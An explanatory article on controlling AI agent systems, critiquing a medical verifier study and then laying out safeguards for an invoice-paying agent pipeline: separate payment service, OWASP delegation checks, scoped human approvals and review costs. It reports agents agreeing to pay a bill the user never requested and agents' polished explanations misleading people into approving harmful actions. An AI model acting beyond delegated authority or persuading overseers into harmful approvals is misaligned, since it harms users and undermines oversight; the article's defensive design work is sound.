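The verifier used the same reference answers that the researchers used for scoring, so a perfect result was almost guaranteed. ChatGPT had generated both the questions and these answers to reflect medical guidelines. A verifier without those answers would have to find the right guideline and apply it to a particular patient. If the guideline is right for a share *r* of patients, and the verifier applies it correctly for a share *v* of those, a verifier that always overrides the doctor will be right about *rv* of the time, however good the doctor is. With invented values of 95% for *r* and 98% for *v*, that is 93.1%. Automatically restoring lisinopril could be dangerous for a pregnant patient, because the drug can harm the fetus.

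The company could check the invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery records, provided that neither the reader nor the supplier can edit them. A database lookup takes little time and no model tokens. But a late delivery record would delay an honest supplier's payment, and if a dishonest employee created the purchase order, a fraudulent invoice would match it.

### Authorising the payment separately

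The orchestrator should be able to request a payment but not make one. A separate payment service would hold the bank credentials and check the recorded approvals, the invoice's hash and the spending limits before releasing money.

The service can also check whether the action falls within the user's request. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a user asked for a change of address, but five honest agents agreed to pay an unrelated bill. At level 2, the OWASP chapter requires software to check both the agent's own permissions and the authority the user delegated to it. Such a check would have blocked the payment despite the agents' agreement, because the user had authorized only a change of address.

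At level 1, the chapter also requires a person to approve high-impact actions such as financial transfers. At level 2, the person must see the exact recipient and amount, and the approval must be valid only for those details, work only once and expire after a set time. This prevents an attacker from using approval for a small payment to make a larger one.

The person may still approve a bad payment. OWASP warns that confident, polished explanations from agents have misled people into approving harmful actions. The approval screen should therefore show the invoice and the recorded decisions of the checker and the accountant, not only the orchestrator's summary.

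Human review also takes more time than the other controls. At two minutes each, 200 invoices a day would take an employee 6 hours and 40 minutes. The company could limit review to large payments and changes of bank details, but a dishonest supplier could then split one large invoice into several small ones. A cumulative limit for each supplier would catch some of these but would also delay payments to honest suppliers that send many invoices.
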